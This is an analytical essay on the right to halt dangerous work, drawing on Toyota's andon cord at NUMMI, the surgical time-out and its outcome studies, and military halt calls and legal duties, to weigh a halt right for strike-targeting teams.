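General Motors closed its assembly plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. The plant was among the company's worst for productivity and quality. Workers had more than 700 formal grievances outstanding, and absenteeism was about 25 percent. Managers at traditional General Motors factories like this one did not let workers stop the line.

Toyota and General Motors reopened the plant in 1984 as NUMMI, which Toyota ran. About 85 percent of the workers NUMMI hired in its first 20 months came from the old plant, including the entire union leadership. Paul Adler interviewed managers, workers and union officials at NUMMI and found that within two years it had become the most productive car assembly plant in the United States. Absenteeism averaged 2.5 percent over the first four years. *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) puts productivity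 at almost twice the old plant's best level, with largely the same workforce and equipment.

Toyota had not been sure the cord would work there. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, recalled heavy arguments about installing it: "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest." Convis's estimate suggests that they did not do this much. Thirty minutes is about 6 percent of an eight-hour shift, and that includes stops for real defects.

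The cord was one of many changes. Toyota replaced more than 80 job classifications for production workers with one, and organised the workers into teams of five to seven, each with its own leader. The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers. NUMMI had none to define work methods, and teams timed and wrote up their own jobs. New workers received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, while American car workers typically got 40 at most in their first year. The company also sent its first 450 team and group leaders to Takaoka for three weeks.

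The contract committed NUMMI to avoid layoffs unless severe economic conditions threatened its survival, and to cut managers' pay before laying anyone off. In return, the union gave up the fund that topped up the pay of laid-off workers at the big American carmakers. When weak sales kept the plant below 65 percent of capacity during much of 1987 and 1988, it laid nobody off and sent workers to training classes.

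NUMMI also built a different car, a version of the Toyota Corolla, which Toyota's engineers had already refined for easy assembly. In a separate article, Adler and Robert Cole compared NUMMI with a Volvo plant. *Point/Counterpoint*, a reply to that article, argues that differences in product design, parts quality and use of capacity make such comparisons unreliable. The same objection applies to comparing NUMMI with the old Fremont plant, so the productivity gain can't show how much the cord contributed.

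Adler also recorded a serious complaint from Bob Silva, a team leader from a dissenting union faction. Silva said group leaders had begun to rush over and pull the cord again at once to keep the line going, sometimes without staying to find out what was wrong. He suspected that senior managers were calculating who caused the downtime. Later interviews suggested that the problem was temporary.

Silva's account shows that a person with the power to lift a halt can defeat workers' right to call one, even when the written rule is unchanged. The workers could still pull the cord, but the group leader ended the hold before anyone had answered the question. Convis may have added to the pressure by judging quality partly on a gradual fall in pulls and stoppages, since a leader can lower both numbers by discouraging workers from pulling the cord.

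NUMMI was also slow to deal with harm that built up gradually. From 1988 to 1992, its recorded rate of work-related injury and illness mostly stayed between 30 and 45 cases per 100 workers a year, which was roughly average for car plants of its size, and did not improve. California's safety regulator cited the company in January 1993 for ergonomic hazards after a model change. A cord works well for a fault that is visible within one cycle, such as a bolt that won't tighten, but a strained wrist comes from thousands of cycles that each look normal. If targeting software made the same small error in assessing a whole class of buildings, analysts who looked at one target at a time could miss it in the same way.

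### Culture, staffing and job security

Japanese culture, which people sometimes credit for the success of Toyota's methods, does not seem to explain it. Schmidt, who was born in Japan and had lived there for 21 years, told Graban that speaking up about problems does not come naturally to Japanese workers because they value harmony so highly. He saw the cord as a way to make speaking up easier. NUMMI is stronger evidence. Its workers came from one of General Motors' more militant plants, yet by 1986 they took 20.8 hours to build a car, compared with 18.0 at Toyota's Takaoka plant.

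Mistrust between workers and managers is a more plausible explanation, and Schifferes used it to explain the Ford figure. But Fremont had plenty of mistrust too, and many of the same people were cooperating within two years. George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, told Adler that if the old managers had come back and run the plant as before, the workers would have gone back to their old ways. His account suggests that trust depends heavily on what managers do. Unemployment probably encouraged cooperation too, since about 40 percent of the workers who lost their jobs at Fremont were still out of work at the end of 1983. Some workers told Adler they still feared another closure.

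Job security doesn't neatly explain the difference. Mark Hogan, a senior General Motors manager at NUMMI, considered the no-layoff promise crucial because it let workers suggest improvements without putting anyone's job at risk. However, long-serving workers at the old plant had been entitled to nearly full pay if they were out of work, while one NUMMI worker thought about the risk of closure every day. Some workers may have felt less secure at the plant where they could stop the line. Protection from blame for pulling the cord probably matters more than protection from layoffs, but Adler's studies did not measure how either affected its use.

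Staffing may help explain the Dearborn case. Liker told Graban, in an account published in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*, that Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened and had created team leaders who were free to answer calls. Ford's finance staff then announced that they would compare the plant with another that built the same series of trucks without such leaders, and would eliminate the role if it did not prove its value. Liker agreed that mistrust played a part but thought the arrangement would have worked with more time, though he acknowledged that he couldn't prove it. Graban later wrote that Ford did drop the role, but he didn't say whether this happened before or after the BBC's count, so it is unclear whether workers stopped calling because nobody came.

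Ford had a similar system at its River Rouge complex in Dearborn long before. According to a 1931 book that Graban cites, workers there could stop the conveyor with an overhead cord, and managers expected them to do so. A numbered light showed the control room where the line had stopped, but the controllers sent a mechanic only if the stop lasted more than two minutes. At Toyota, two minutes is more than two full work cycles.

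No study in this literature varies response time while holding trust, staffing and job security constant, so the separate effects of these four factors are unknown. Response time is still the easiest place for a targeting cell to start, because a commander can assign officers to answer holds but can't order analysts to trust them. The commander can also expect the question Ford's finance staff asked, because those officers will seem to have little to do on quiet days.

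## The surgical time-out

Surgical teams pause before every operation, whether or not anyone has a doubt. On a rig or an assembly line, somebody has to call for the halt, which tells colleagues that something may be wrong. Because the surgical pause is routine, nobody has to accuse anyone to start it, and a nurse can raise a doubt when everyone is already supposed to be listening.

Scheduling the time-out doesn't make disagreeing easy, however, because a nurse who says the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee is still contradicting the surgeon.

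### The Universal Protocol

The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that accredits most American hospitals, has for about two decades required a set of checks called the Universal Protocol to prevent operations on the wrong patient, at the wrong site or of the wrong kind. The Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025) gives the version that took effect for outpatient centres in January 2026. Hospitals must carry out the protocol's same three steps under the Joint Commission's *Right Patient, Right Care* goal.

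Suppose a patient is due to have the left kidney removed. The first step, verification, can begin weeks earlier, when the hospital schedules the operation. Staff check that the consent form, medical history and scans are available, carry the right patient's details and agree with each other. They also check the details with the patient if possible. If the consent form lists the left kidney but the scan report lists the right, staff must resolve the difference before surgery starts.

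In the second step, the surgeon marks the patient's skin, if possible with the patient awake and taking part. The mark must stay visible after staff have cleaned the skin and draped the patient. The person accountable for the operation, who will be present for it, must normally make the mark, but a hospital may let a supervised trainee who knows the patient do it in limited circumstances.

The time-out is the third step, immediately before the incision. Team members stop other activities as far as they can and confirm the patient, site and procedure one last time. If a different surgeon then performs a second procedure on the same patient, the team must do another time-out.

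Patients are a valuable check because they usually know which side hurts and have the strongest reason to speak up. Targeting has no equivalent, since nobody can ask the people in a warehouse whether it is the right one. A targeting cell would need independent evidence from another source, perhaps an analyst who has not worked on the target folder.

### Who speaks and what happens if someone disagrees

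A designated team member starts the time-out. It involves the surgeon, the anaesthesia staff, the operating room technician, the circulating nurse (who fetches supplies and keeps records) and anyone else who will be active in the operation from the beginning. They must agree on the patient's identity, the surgical site and the procedure, and someone must record that they completed the time-out.

The surgical team may not begin until it has resolved every question or concern. The original protocol, reproduced in *Mark the site and take time out before surgery begins*, called this a "fail-safe" mode. A strike that proceeds unless someone objects in time has the opposite default.

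Because everyone has to agree, one person's dissent should be enough to hold the operation. But the protocol does not specify who decides that a question has been resolved and the operation can proceed, or what happens if the surgeon is satisfied and the nurse is not. In practice, the surgeon is probably best placed to decide. The offshore rule is clearer because it requires everyone on the rig to know who can restart the work.

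The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, published in 2008, places the time-out between two other pauses. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists the checklist's 19 items as follows.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they confirm aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | At least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional | The patient has confirmed their identity, the site, the procedure and their consent. The site is marked if necessary. The blood-oxygen monitor works. The team knows about allergies and is ready for breathing problems and heavy bleeding. |
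| Time out, before the incision | The whole team | Everyone has given their name and role. The patient, site and procedure are correct. The surgeon describes the critical steps, expected duration and blood loss. Anaesthesia staff raise concerns about this patient, and nurses report on sterility and equipment. The patient has had any antibiotics needed within the past hour, and the right scans are on display. |
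| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | A nurse reads the items aloud to the team | The record names the right procedure. The counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete, and specimens have the right labels. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthesia professional review concerns about recovery. |

The time-out requires each profession to contribute something the others may not know. This is more demanding than asking whether everyone agrees, which a person can answer without thinking.

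In the kidney case, suppose the nurse reads "left kidney" from the consent form during the time-out, and the anaesthetist notices that the tumour on the displayed scan appears to be on the right. The anaesthetist only has to ask about it for the surgeon to put down the scalpel while someone checks whether the scan belongs to this patient and is displayed the right way round. If the scan was just reversed, the operation starts a few minutes late. If the consent form is wrong, the team can't simply switch sides, because the patient is asleep and has agreed to a different operation.

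The World Health Organization's implementation manual recommends putting one person, often the circulating nurse, in charge of the checklist. That person should keep the team from moving on until it has dealt with each item. The manual warns that this may irritate colleagues, so even a scheduled pause depends on someone being willing to enforce it.

### What the outcome studies found

The checklist spread quickly because of a study by Haynes and colleagues. They recorded deaths and complications among adults and older teenagers having operations other than heart surgery at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They then introduced the checklist and recorded the same outcomes again.

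A provincial policy led almost every hospital in Ontario to adopt a surgical safety checklist between 2008 and 2010. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used health service records to compare a three-month period before adoption with a three-month period after it at each of 101 hospitals.

The third major study was a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, which Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually receives the intervention, in random order. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another over ten months, so those still waiting served as a comparison for those already using it.

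| Study | Operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2007–08 | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2008–10 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Norway, 2009–10 | 2,212 and 2,263 | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The Ontario result is less definite than the common summary that checklists don't work. After adjustment, the odds of death were 9 percent lower once hospitals had the checklist, and the data were compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. That range rules out the near-halving in the eight-hospital study. A drop of 0.06 percentage points, if real, would still mean one fewer death in about 1,700 operations.

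Later studies of whole populations were more favourable. Several researchers from the eight-hospital study helped run a voluntary checklist programme in South Carolina, and in 2017 they reported on the 14 hospitals that completed it. The death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery at those hospitals fell from 3.4 percent in 2010 to 2.8 percent in 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. However, hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme may be better run in other ways.

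Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found that the hospital death rate among surgical patients in Scotland fell from 0.76 percent in 2000 to 0.46 percent in 2014. The rate fell fastest while hospitals were adopting the checklist, and it did not improve similarly among patients who did not have surgery. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider patient safety programme, so the checklist may not account for the whole decline.

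### Why the results differ

The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so other changes during the year could have affected the results. The study itself could have affected them too, because people often work more carefully when they know someone is measuring their results (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room did not explain the fall in complications, but the teams knew about the study even when nobody was watching.

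The results from individual hospitals also make it hard to credit the pause for the improvement. One hospital in a high-income country already confirmed every patient's identity and operative site aloud before the study. There, 94 percent of patients received all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked, both before and after. The hospital's complication rate still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent, so something other than those measures must have been responsible, and chance may have played a part.

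At a hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and infections at the surgical site fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Timely antibiotics plausibly caused much of that drop. The checklist prompted staff to give them on time, which didn't require anyone to challenge a colleague or delay an operation.

The Norwegian trial is stronger because chance determined when each specialty started using the checklist. But *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, points out that the groups differed in their mix of specialties, anaesthesia and emergencies. The trial also excluded the 25.6 percent of operations in the checklist phase where teams did not comply with it. If teams tended to skip the checklist when a patient was deteriorating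 or the day was going badly, excluding those operations would make the checklist look better than it was.

Norway's results also suggest that reminders matter. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen 2019), a further analysis of the trial, found that the share of patients given antibiotics before the incision rose from about 55 to 63 percent after the checklist was introduced, and surgical infections fell by about half.

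The review also covers a trial at one Indian hospital, where researchers randomly assigned 700 patients to have surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell, but the overall complication rate did not. The same staff treated both groups, so habits from the checklist could have carried over to patients in the group without it.

The Ontario patients had less room for improvement. Roughly a fifth of their operations were eye procedures, and about 61 percent were day cases, compared with about 10 percent in the eight-hospital study. But Urbach and colleagues also found no significant reduction in deaths among emergency patients, who were at much higher risk and whose death rate fell from 4.5 to 4.1 percent.

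Surgery tends to get safer over time, which makes any new practice look better in a before-and-after comparison. Ontario's hospitals showed no clear effect despite this bias, so underlying trends probably don't explain the result.

The more important question is whether Ontario's teams really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in 92 percent of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98 percent after that. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted these figures in an editorial summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational or other special programme. The province also published each hospital's compliance rate, which gave hospitals a reason to get the form completed but did not measure how well teams did the checks.

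Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by about three quarters among patients whose checklist was complete, but rose by more than half among those whose team had not completed it at all. Skipping the checklist is unlikely to have caused that rise. Those patients were probably sicker to begin with, and the same difference would exaggerate the benefit of a complete checklist.

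Together, the studies make it plausible that the whole checklist has a moderate benefit, especially when hospitals put effort into introducing it. They provide much weaker evidence about halting, because none of the three main studies counted how often someone stopped a case or measured wrong-site surgery as a separate outcome. A fall in infections doesn't show that a scheduled pause would prevent military strikes on the wrong target.

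### How often wrong-site surgery still happens

Hospitals reported 127 wrong surgeries to the Joint Commission in 2024, up from 112 in 2023, according to the commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025). In 86 of them the team operated at the wrong site, and 48 of those were on the wrong side of the body. The others involved the wrong patient, procedure or implant. No deaths were attributed to these errors, but 36 percent caused severe permanent harm.

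These reports are voluntary, so the Joint Commission warns against using them to infer rates or trends. They probably miss most cases. A Joint Commission Resources newsletter (2022) repeats an estimate of 40 wrong-site surgeries a week in the United States, or about 2,080 a year. If that is roughly right, the 86 reported cases are about 4 percent of the total. The estimate dates from 2011 or earlier, though, and may not describe current practice.

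Comparisons with later years will be harder because the Joint Commission changed its framework for serious events in January 2026 to match a national list of 28 kinds of event (Jacobs, 2026). In October, Texas Public Radio's *New investigation reveals hundreds of Texans have suffered from potentially deadly surgical mistakes* (2026) covered a Dallas Morning News investigation that found at least 200 reported "never events" a year in Texas hospitals. These are errors that should never occur, and the count includes other kinds, such as objects left inside patients. England's health safety investigators are now studying how hospitals share and use such data (Mitchell, 2026, *Improving surgical safety through reporting, monitoring and learning*).

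Wrong-site surgery is so rare that better reporting would not solve the statistical problem. If it happened once in 100,000 operations, a rate chosen for illustration, the expected number of cases among the Ontario study's 109,341 operations before the checklist would be about one. Even if the checklist prevented half of all cases, a study would need about 4.7 million operations before the checklist and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold.

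A military force would have the same problem proving that a right to halt strikes prevents mistaken ones, unless mistakes were much more common than in surgery. It could have even less data, because it may never learn who was in a building it destroyed, whereas a hospital eventually finds out that a surgeon removed the wrong kidney. Recording the errors that people catch before a strike would provide more cases to study.

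Clarke and colleagues (2007) examined 427 reports from Pennsylvania hospitals over 30 months. In 253 of them, someone caught the error before surgery began; in the other 174, the operation had started. Patients caught 57 of the 253 errors, checks of consent forms revealed 43, and circulating nurses caught 30. In 31 cases a formal time-out failed to prevent the error.

These figures are the closest available estimate of how often someone stops a case, but they lack a denominator. Nobody counted the time-outs in which a team member raised a concern that proved unfounded, or saw a problem and kept quiet. The figures suggest that the last pause should not be the only check, since many of the errors were caught by patients or through paperwork.

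Some errors also happen before the time-out. Nerve blocks and pain injections made up a third of the wrong-side procedures in the Joint Commission's 2024 figures. A pause just before the incision comes too late to stop an anaesthetist from injecting the wrong side before an operation. The Universal Protocol requires a time-out before invasive procedures other than surgery, and it lets organisations add one before anaesthesia. In a targeting cell, a pause before weapon release would similarly come too late to reverse some earlier decisions, such as sending an aircraft that can't safely turn back.

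### How the pause becomes a ritual

Teams have skipped or shortened the time-out for as long as it has been required. Compliance was 79 percent in 2008, according to *Changes to Universal Protocol released* (2009). In 2024, missing or incomplete time-outs were still among the leading contributors to wrong surgery, making up 10 percent of the 1,520 contributing factors that the Joint Commission identified. That is about 150 time-out factors across 127 wrong surgeries, so some cases must have had more than one. The number of cases with a faulty time-out is therefore unknown, but the problem was clearly common.

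Official records can hide skipped checks. Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed full compliance with the checks before incision. On average, teams carried out 4 of the 13 checks, and no team did all of them. Teams seldom skipped confirming the patient's name and the procedure, but they tended to skip the rest of the conversation, when someone might raise a concern that the form doesn't cover.

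A check predictably becomes a ritual when what it checks is almost never wrong. A nurse who takes part in five time-outs a day, 200 days a year, does 1,000 annually. If one in 10,000 patients reached the time-out with an undetected error, ten times the rate of wrong-site surgery assumed above, the nurse would encounter such an error about once every ten years. The nurse hears "correct" thousands of times in between and may stop listening for anything else. A surgeon who has never seen a time-out catch a mistake may start to treat it as a delay.

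A busy targeting cell could reach this point much faster. At the pace of about 340 targets a day reported for the campaign against Iran, a team that paused before every strike would do more time-outs in three days than the nurse does in a year. Reserving the full pause for strikes with a particular risk, such as a target near homes, would keep the number down. But somebody would then have to identify the risky cases in advance, and a mistaken database entry can make a dangerous target look routine.

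The wording of the questions can help keep people alert. "Left kidney, everyone agree?" encourages people to say yes, and silence is easily taken as agreement. "Which kidney are we removing, and how do you know?" is harder to answer without looking. This question works best if each person checks a different source: the nurse reads the consent form, the surgeon points to the mark and the anaesthetist checks the scan. If all three read from the same form, they can agree and still be wrong. In the same way, a targeting team that checks the coordinates against the folder will confirm that the weapon is aimed at the listed building, even if the folder describes a school as a barracks.

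Hospitals can also have someone watch a sample of time-outs instead of counting completed forms, and can run drills with planted errors to see whether anyone objects. Teams may be more careful when observed, so the sample will probably make them look better than they usually are, but the difference between what Levy and colleagues saw and what their hospital recorded was large enough to detect anyway.

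## Halt calls and legal duties that armed forces already have

Armed forces already let junior people stop dangerous activities, including the firing of weapons. This matters because an officer might reasonably question whether methods from hospitals and car plants could work in a unit that has to keep fighting while someone checks a doubt. Most existing halt calls protect the force's own members. A separate legal duty protects civilians near the target, but it applies only once a mistake has become apparent.

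### Calls that stop a gun

*Standard Phraseology*, an undated US Navy information sheet for gunnery officers, allows anyone who recognises a dangerous or unsafe condition to order "Silence". A sailor might shout it on seeing a shipmate's sleeve caught in the machinery that loads a ship's gun. Everyone in the group then freezes, whatever their rank. The most senior person in the group takes charge of fixing the problem, and the supervisor on the spot calls "Carry On" when it is safe to resume. As under the offshore rule, the person who called the stop has no say in the restart.

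The sheet does not restrict "Silence" to exercises. Crews are supposed to use only the standard words in training and to repeat orders back exactly, because a misunderstood gun order can endanger the ship.

Artillery crews and warships firing at targets on land use the command "check firing". According to *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, part of the manual for a naval gunfire simulator, anyone who notices an unsafe situation can give it, for example when a friendly patrol is walking towards where the shells are landing. The ship stops firing immediately, and the mission can continue only when the person who called the halt cancels it. This protects the caller's judgement better than the offshore rule does, since no superior can resume firing before the caller is satisfied. It could also prevent the ship from resuming fire if the caller's radio fails.

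A simulator manual is weaker evidence than a service's own orders. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (ALSSA, 2025), a list of radio code words that the American services share, officially defines "check fire" as an immediate pause that may require coordination to lift. It does not specify who may call or lift the pause.

Gun crews also have a safety check that doesn't depend on a halt call. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 6-50* (1996), a manual for cannon batteries, the chief of each howitzer section must verify the aiming data and make sure the crew fires only if the data is safe. Refusing to fire on unsafe data is therefore part of the section chief's duty. The officer who directs the battery's fire also makes independent safety calculations.

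American manuals use some of these words inconsistently:

| Call | Navy gunnery sheet | Multi-service code |
|---|---|---|
| Check fire | Stop after firing has begun. Keep tracking the target and stay ready to resume. | Pause fire immediately. Resuming may require coordination. |
| Cease fire | Stop firing and drop the aiming solution, but keep tracking. | Stop firing, or do not start. Keep tracking. Missiles in flight continue to their targets. |
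| Hold fire | Do not fire, but keep the aiming solution. Used when the target's identity is unclear or nobody has designated it as a target yet. | Emergency order to stop firing at a designated target and destroy any missiles in flight. |

ALSSA also notes that its meaning of "hold fire" differs from NATO's and that "check fire" is not on NATO's list of terms. If a targeting cell used "hold fire" to mean a short pause, a missile crew could destroy its missiles, or an allied crew could take the term to mean something else again.

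### The flight deck

The best-known account of juniors halting a military operation comes from American aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior. They explained that events on deck can happen too quickly for anyone to appeal through the chain of command. If a sailor sees a loose tool in front of a running jet engine, for example, a report to a petty officer may arrive too late.

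Superiors could later review or criticise the sailor's judgement, but they did not penalise a mistaken halt, and they often publicly congratulated a sailor who was right. The article says the authority applies "under the proper circumstances" but does not list them. It also does not identify who restarts flying, though this is presumably the air officer, who runs the deck.

The deck rule makes halting a duty and protects people who halt by mistake. The article does not report how the Navy treated sailors who saw a danger and did nothing. The Chemical Safety Board worried about how such people would be treated if stop-work became a duty.

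Besides having the right to halt, crew members habitually checked each other's work. During a landing, people in different parts of the ship listened to the same radio exchanges for departures from routine. As many as a dozen might follow the settings of the arresting gear, the cables that catch an aircraft as it lands. The gear has four separate engines, which must be set for the aircraft's weight and speed at each landing. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years.

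This record can't show how much the right to call a halt contributed. The Navy did not document setting errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how often a sailor spoke up. Rochlin and colleagues did not count how often anyone suspended flying. They called their findings preliminary and wrote for a naval audience whose hospitality they acknowledged.

They observed two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains during training and a voyage across the Pacific, but never in combat. One researcher also watched the first sea trials of a third carrier. The researchers noted that war shifts the balance between safety and effectiveness, and that the Navy must then accept some risks to get units where it needs them. A deckhand's right to halt flights may well survive in wartime, since a crash on deck can put the whole ship out of action, but the study did not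 test this.

The right also seems to have applied only on the flight deck. Roberts thought similar rules would help on the navigation bridge, which was run more formally, so sailors there evidently did not have the same freedom. Both groups served in the same navy and on the same ships, which suggests that military discipline neither requires nor rules out a halt right. The flight deck was probably different because its dangers were fast and visible and threatened everyone there.

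### Halting in the air

Pilots stop a mock fight by calling "Knock-It-Off". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) requires the call when a dangerous situation is developing, an unexpected aircraft enters the area and makes the mission unsafe, the weather falls below the minimum, or an aircraft has a fault that affects safety. Exercise participants also use it when they have met their training goals or can't meet them.

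Everyone then stops manoeuvring, moves to a safe altitude and acknowledges the call in turn. Before they resume, they must deal with the problem and get spoken clearance from the flight lead, mission commander or exercise director. The restart signal is "Fight's on".

"Terminate" is a smaller halt that stops the manoeuvring around one aircraft, or in one part of a larger exercise, while the rest carries on. Pilots use it when safety is not at stake, for example after reaching a limit in the training rules, and can signal it by rocking their wings.

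The Air Force manual does not specify who may make either call. But *Knock-it-Off (KIO)/Terminate*, an undated Navy flight-training text based on an earlier set of Air Force rules, notes beside "Terminate" that "anybody can call this", and it instructs flight members to call "Knock-It-Off" whenever one of its listed situations arises. A wingman who calls "Knock-It-Off" gives the leader the reason at the end of the radio call.

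Both texts list loss of situational awareness as a ground for calling "Knock-It-Off", so a pilot who no longer knows where the other aircraft are doesn't have to show that a collision is coming. This is the closest existing military call to halting on doubt. It would suit an analyst who no longer understands why a warehouse is on the target list but can't say that it is the wrong target.

The call also has to reach everyone. If the opposing sides in an exercise use different frequencies, the controllers must be able to listen and broadcast on all of them, and must pass on a "Knock-It-Off" immediately. Anyone imitating the other side's radio traffic as part of the exercise may not fake this call.

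None of this carries over directly to combat. ALSSA labels "Knock-It-Off" "training use only" and defines "Terminate" as a training call. The restriction makes sense because a pilot who stopped manoeuvring and climbed to a safe altitude during a real fight might be shot down.

The call for stopping a real attack is "Abort", which ends the attack before the weapon is released. It is especially important in close air support, where aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, with a controller on the ground or in another aircraft directing the attacking aircraft. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, any participant can say "Abort, abort, abort", unless the group has agreed to use a code instead.

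"Any player" probably means anyone taking part on that radio channel. The imagery analyst in the warehouse case is not on it, so would have to persuade somebody who is. American controllers have learned to give an abort by voice first, even when they have a digital link to the aircraft.

The type of control determines what happens if nobody calls an abort. In the two stricter types, the pilot must hear "cleared hot" before releasing a weapon at a specific target, so the attack does not go ahead if the controller says nothing. A pilot who has aborted needs a new clearance to try again. In the loosest type, the controller clears a crew to attack any target within set limits. The crew then needs no further permission, so anyone who develops a doubt has to speak up in time to stop the attack.

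Controllers can also give a milder call than an abort, "continue dry," which lets the pilot fly the pass without releasing weapons. Like the fixed-position stop at Toyota, it allows work to continue but holds back the step that would be hard to undo. The aircraft stays over the target area in case the doubt is resolved.

### Whose safety the calls protect

Most of these calls exist to protect the people who use them. "Silence" protects the gun crew, "Knock-It-Off" protects pilots from each other, and the flight-deck rule protects sailors and aircraft. Check firing could in principle cover any unsafe situation, but it appears in the simulator manual without any mention of civilians.

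Two Navy procedures are exceptions. The Navy's version of "hold fire" is for doubt about what the target is. Its gunnery crews also have observers who look along the line from the gun to the target and report "checksight foul" if they see anything other than the intended target, such as a fishing boat. The report isn't an order to stop, but firing after hearing it would be reckless.

The shared radio codes also include "bittersweet", a warning that an attack may hit friendly or neutral parties, and "Geneva", which identifies an aircraft, ship or position whose markings show that the Geneva Conventions protect it. "Slant" gives the number of men, women and children at a location, and "investigate" is a request to verify the identity of a target, the expected civilian harm or compliance with the rules of engagement. A crew member can therefore use words that every American service already recognises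 to raise the doubts that matter most in a targeting cell.

However, these codes do not give anyone the power to pause an attack while others look for the answer. "Abort" could, because its definition does not limit the grounds for calling it. It is less clear whether a junior participant would feel free to call it because a building looked like a school.

It is easier to give juniors a right to halt operations over dangers to their own side. The deckhand and the pilot can often see the danger themselves, and the people they interrupt stand to benefit. Halting a training flight by mistake does little harm. An analyst who questions a strike is usually protecting strangers, may have only an indirect sign that something is wrong, and could help an enemy escape if the doubt is mistaken. A halt right could still work in a targeting cell, but these differences make the success of the flight-deck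 rule only modest evidence that it would.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists precautions to protect civilians during attacks. Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

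The treaty already provides for both a hold ("suspended") and a cancellation ("cancelled"). The treaty's preceding paragraph applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the rule on cancelling does not specify who must act. Lawyers generally read it as also covering the people who carry out the attack, who may be the only ones able to see that something has changed.

States have disagreed about how far down the ranks the duty applies. Switzerland accepted the precautions only for commanders at battalion level and above until it withdrew that reservation in 2005. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so.

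On the British view, an imagery analyst who can only tell a supervisor about the bicycles has no duty to stop the strike, because the analyst lacks the authority. A right to halt strikes would give the analyst that authority, and might also create the legal duty. A rule that called halting optional could not remove any such duty, because a state can't narrow its treaty obligations by rewriting its own procedures.

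An analyst who had only a doubt and did not raise it would still be unlikely to face criminal liability, because the Protocol's most serious offences involve wilful attacks on civilians, or attacks launched knowing that the civilian harm will be excessive. But a military force could discipline the analyst for negligence, so whoever drafts the rule should decide in advance what is expected of someone who stays silent.

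The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but has never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind it as a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in a 2005 study that a similar duty is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The study's version of the duty requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The US government criticised the study's methods and did not accept its rules as a whole.

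The disagreement is narrower in practice. The United States accepts that its forces may not deliberately attack civilians or civilian objects, so a crew that learns the warehouse is a school has to stop, whatever the US position on Article 57. In its law of war manual, the Pentagon also treats cancelling or suspending an attack in response to new information as a possible precaution. The American position leaves more room for argument about what is feasible and how much civilian harm is excessive.

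### Refusing an order and halting on doubt

Service members also have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. The Pentagon's manual gives the example of an order to fire on shipwrecked people. Under American military law, a subordinate may otherwise presume that an order is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it risks being wrong. This duty works quite differently from a right to halt a strike, although it is sometimes treated as if it already let any member of a force stop a bad one.

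| | Refusing an unlawful order | Cancelling or suspending an attack | Using a halt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The person who received the order | Someone able to stop the attack | Any member of the targeting cell |
| What triggers it | The order is clearly unlawful | It has become apparent that the target is protected or the harm excessive | A doubt that someone can state as a question |
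| What stops | That person's own part, though someone else may carry it out | The attack | The strike, until someone answers the question |
| If the person was wrong | Possible punishment for disobedience | A delayed strike or a lost opportunity | A delay without a penalty, if the rule follows the flight deck's example |

A mistaken strike rarely begins with a clearly unlawful order. A commander might approve an attack on a warehouse because they honestly believe it holds rockets, and everyone who reads the target brief has reason to think the order is lawful. If the brief is wrong, the pilot has no apparent reason to refuse the order until someone discovers the error.

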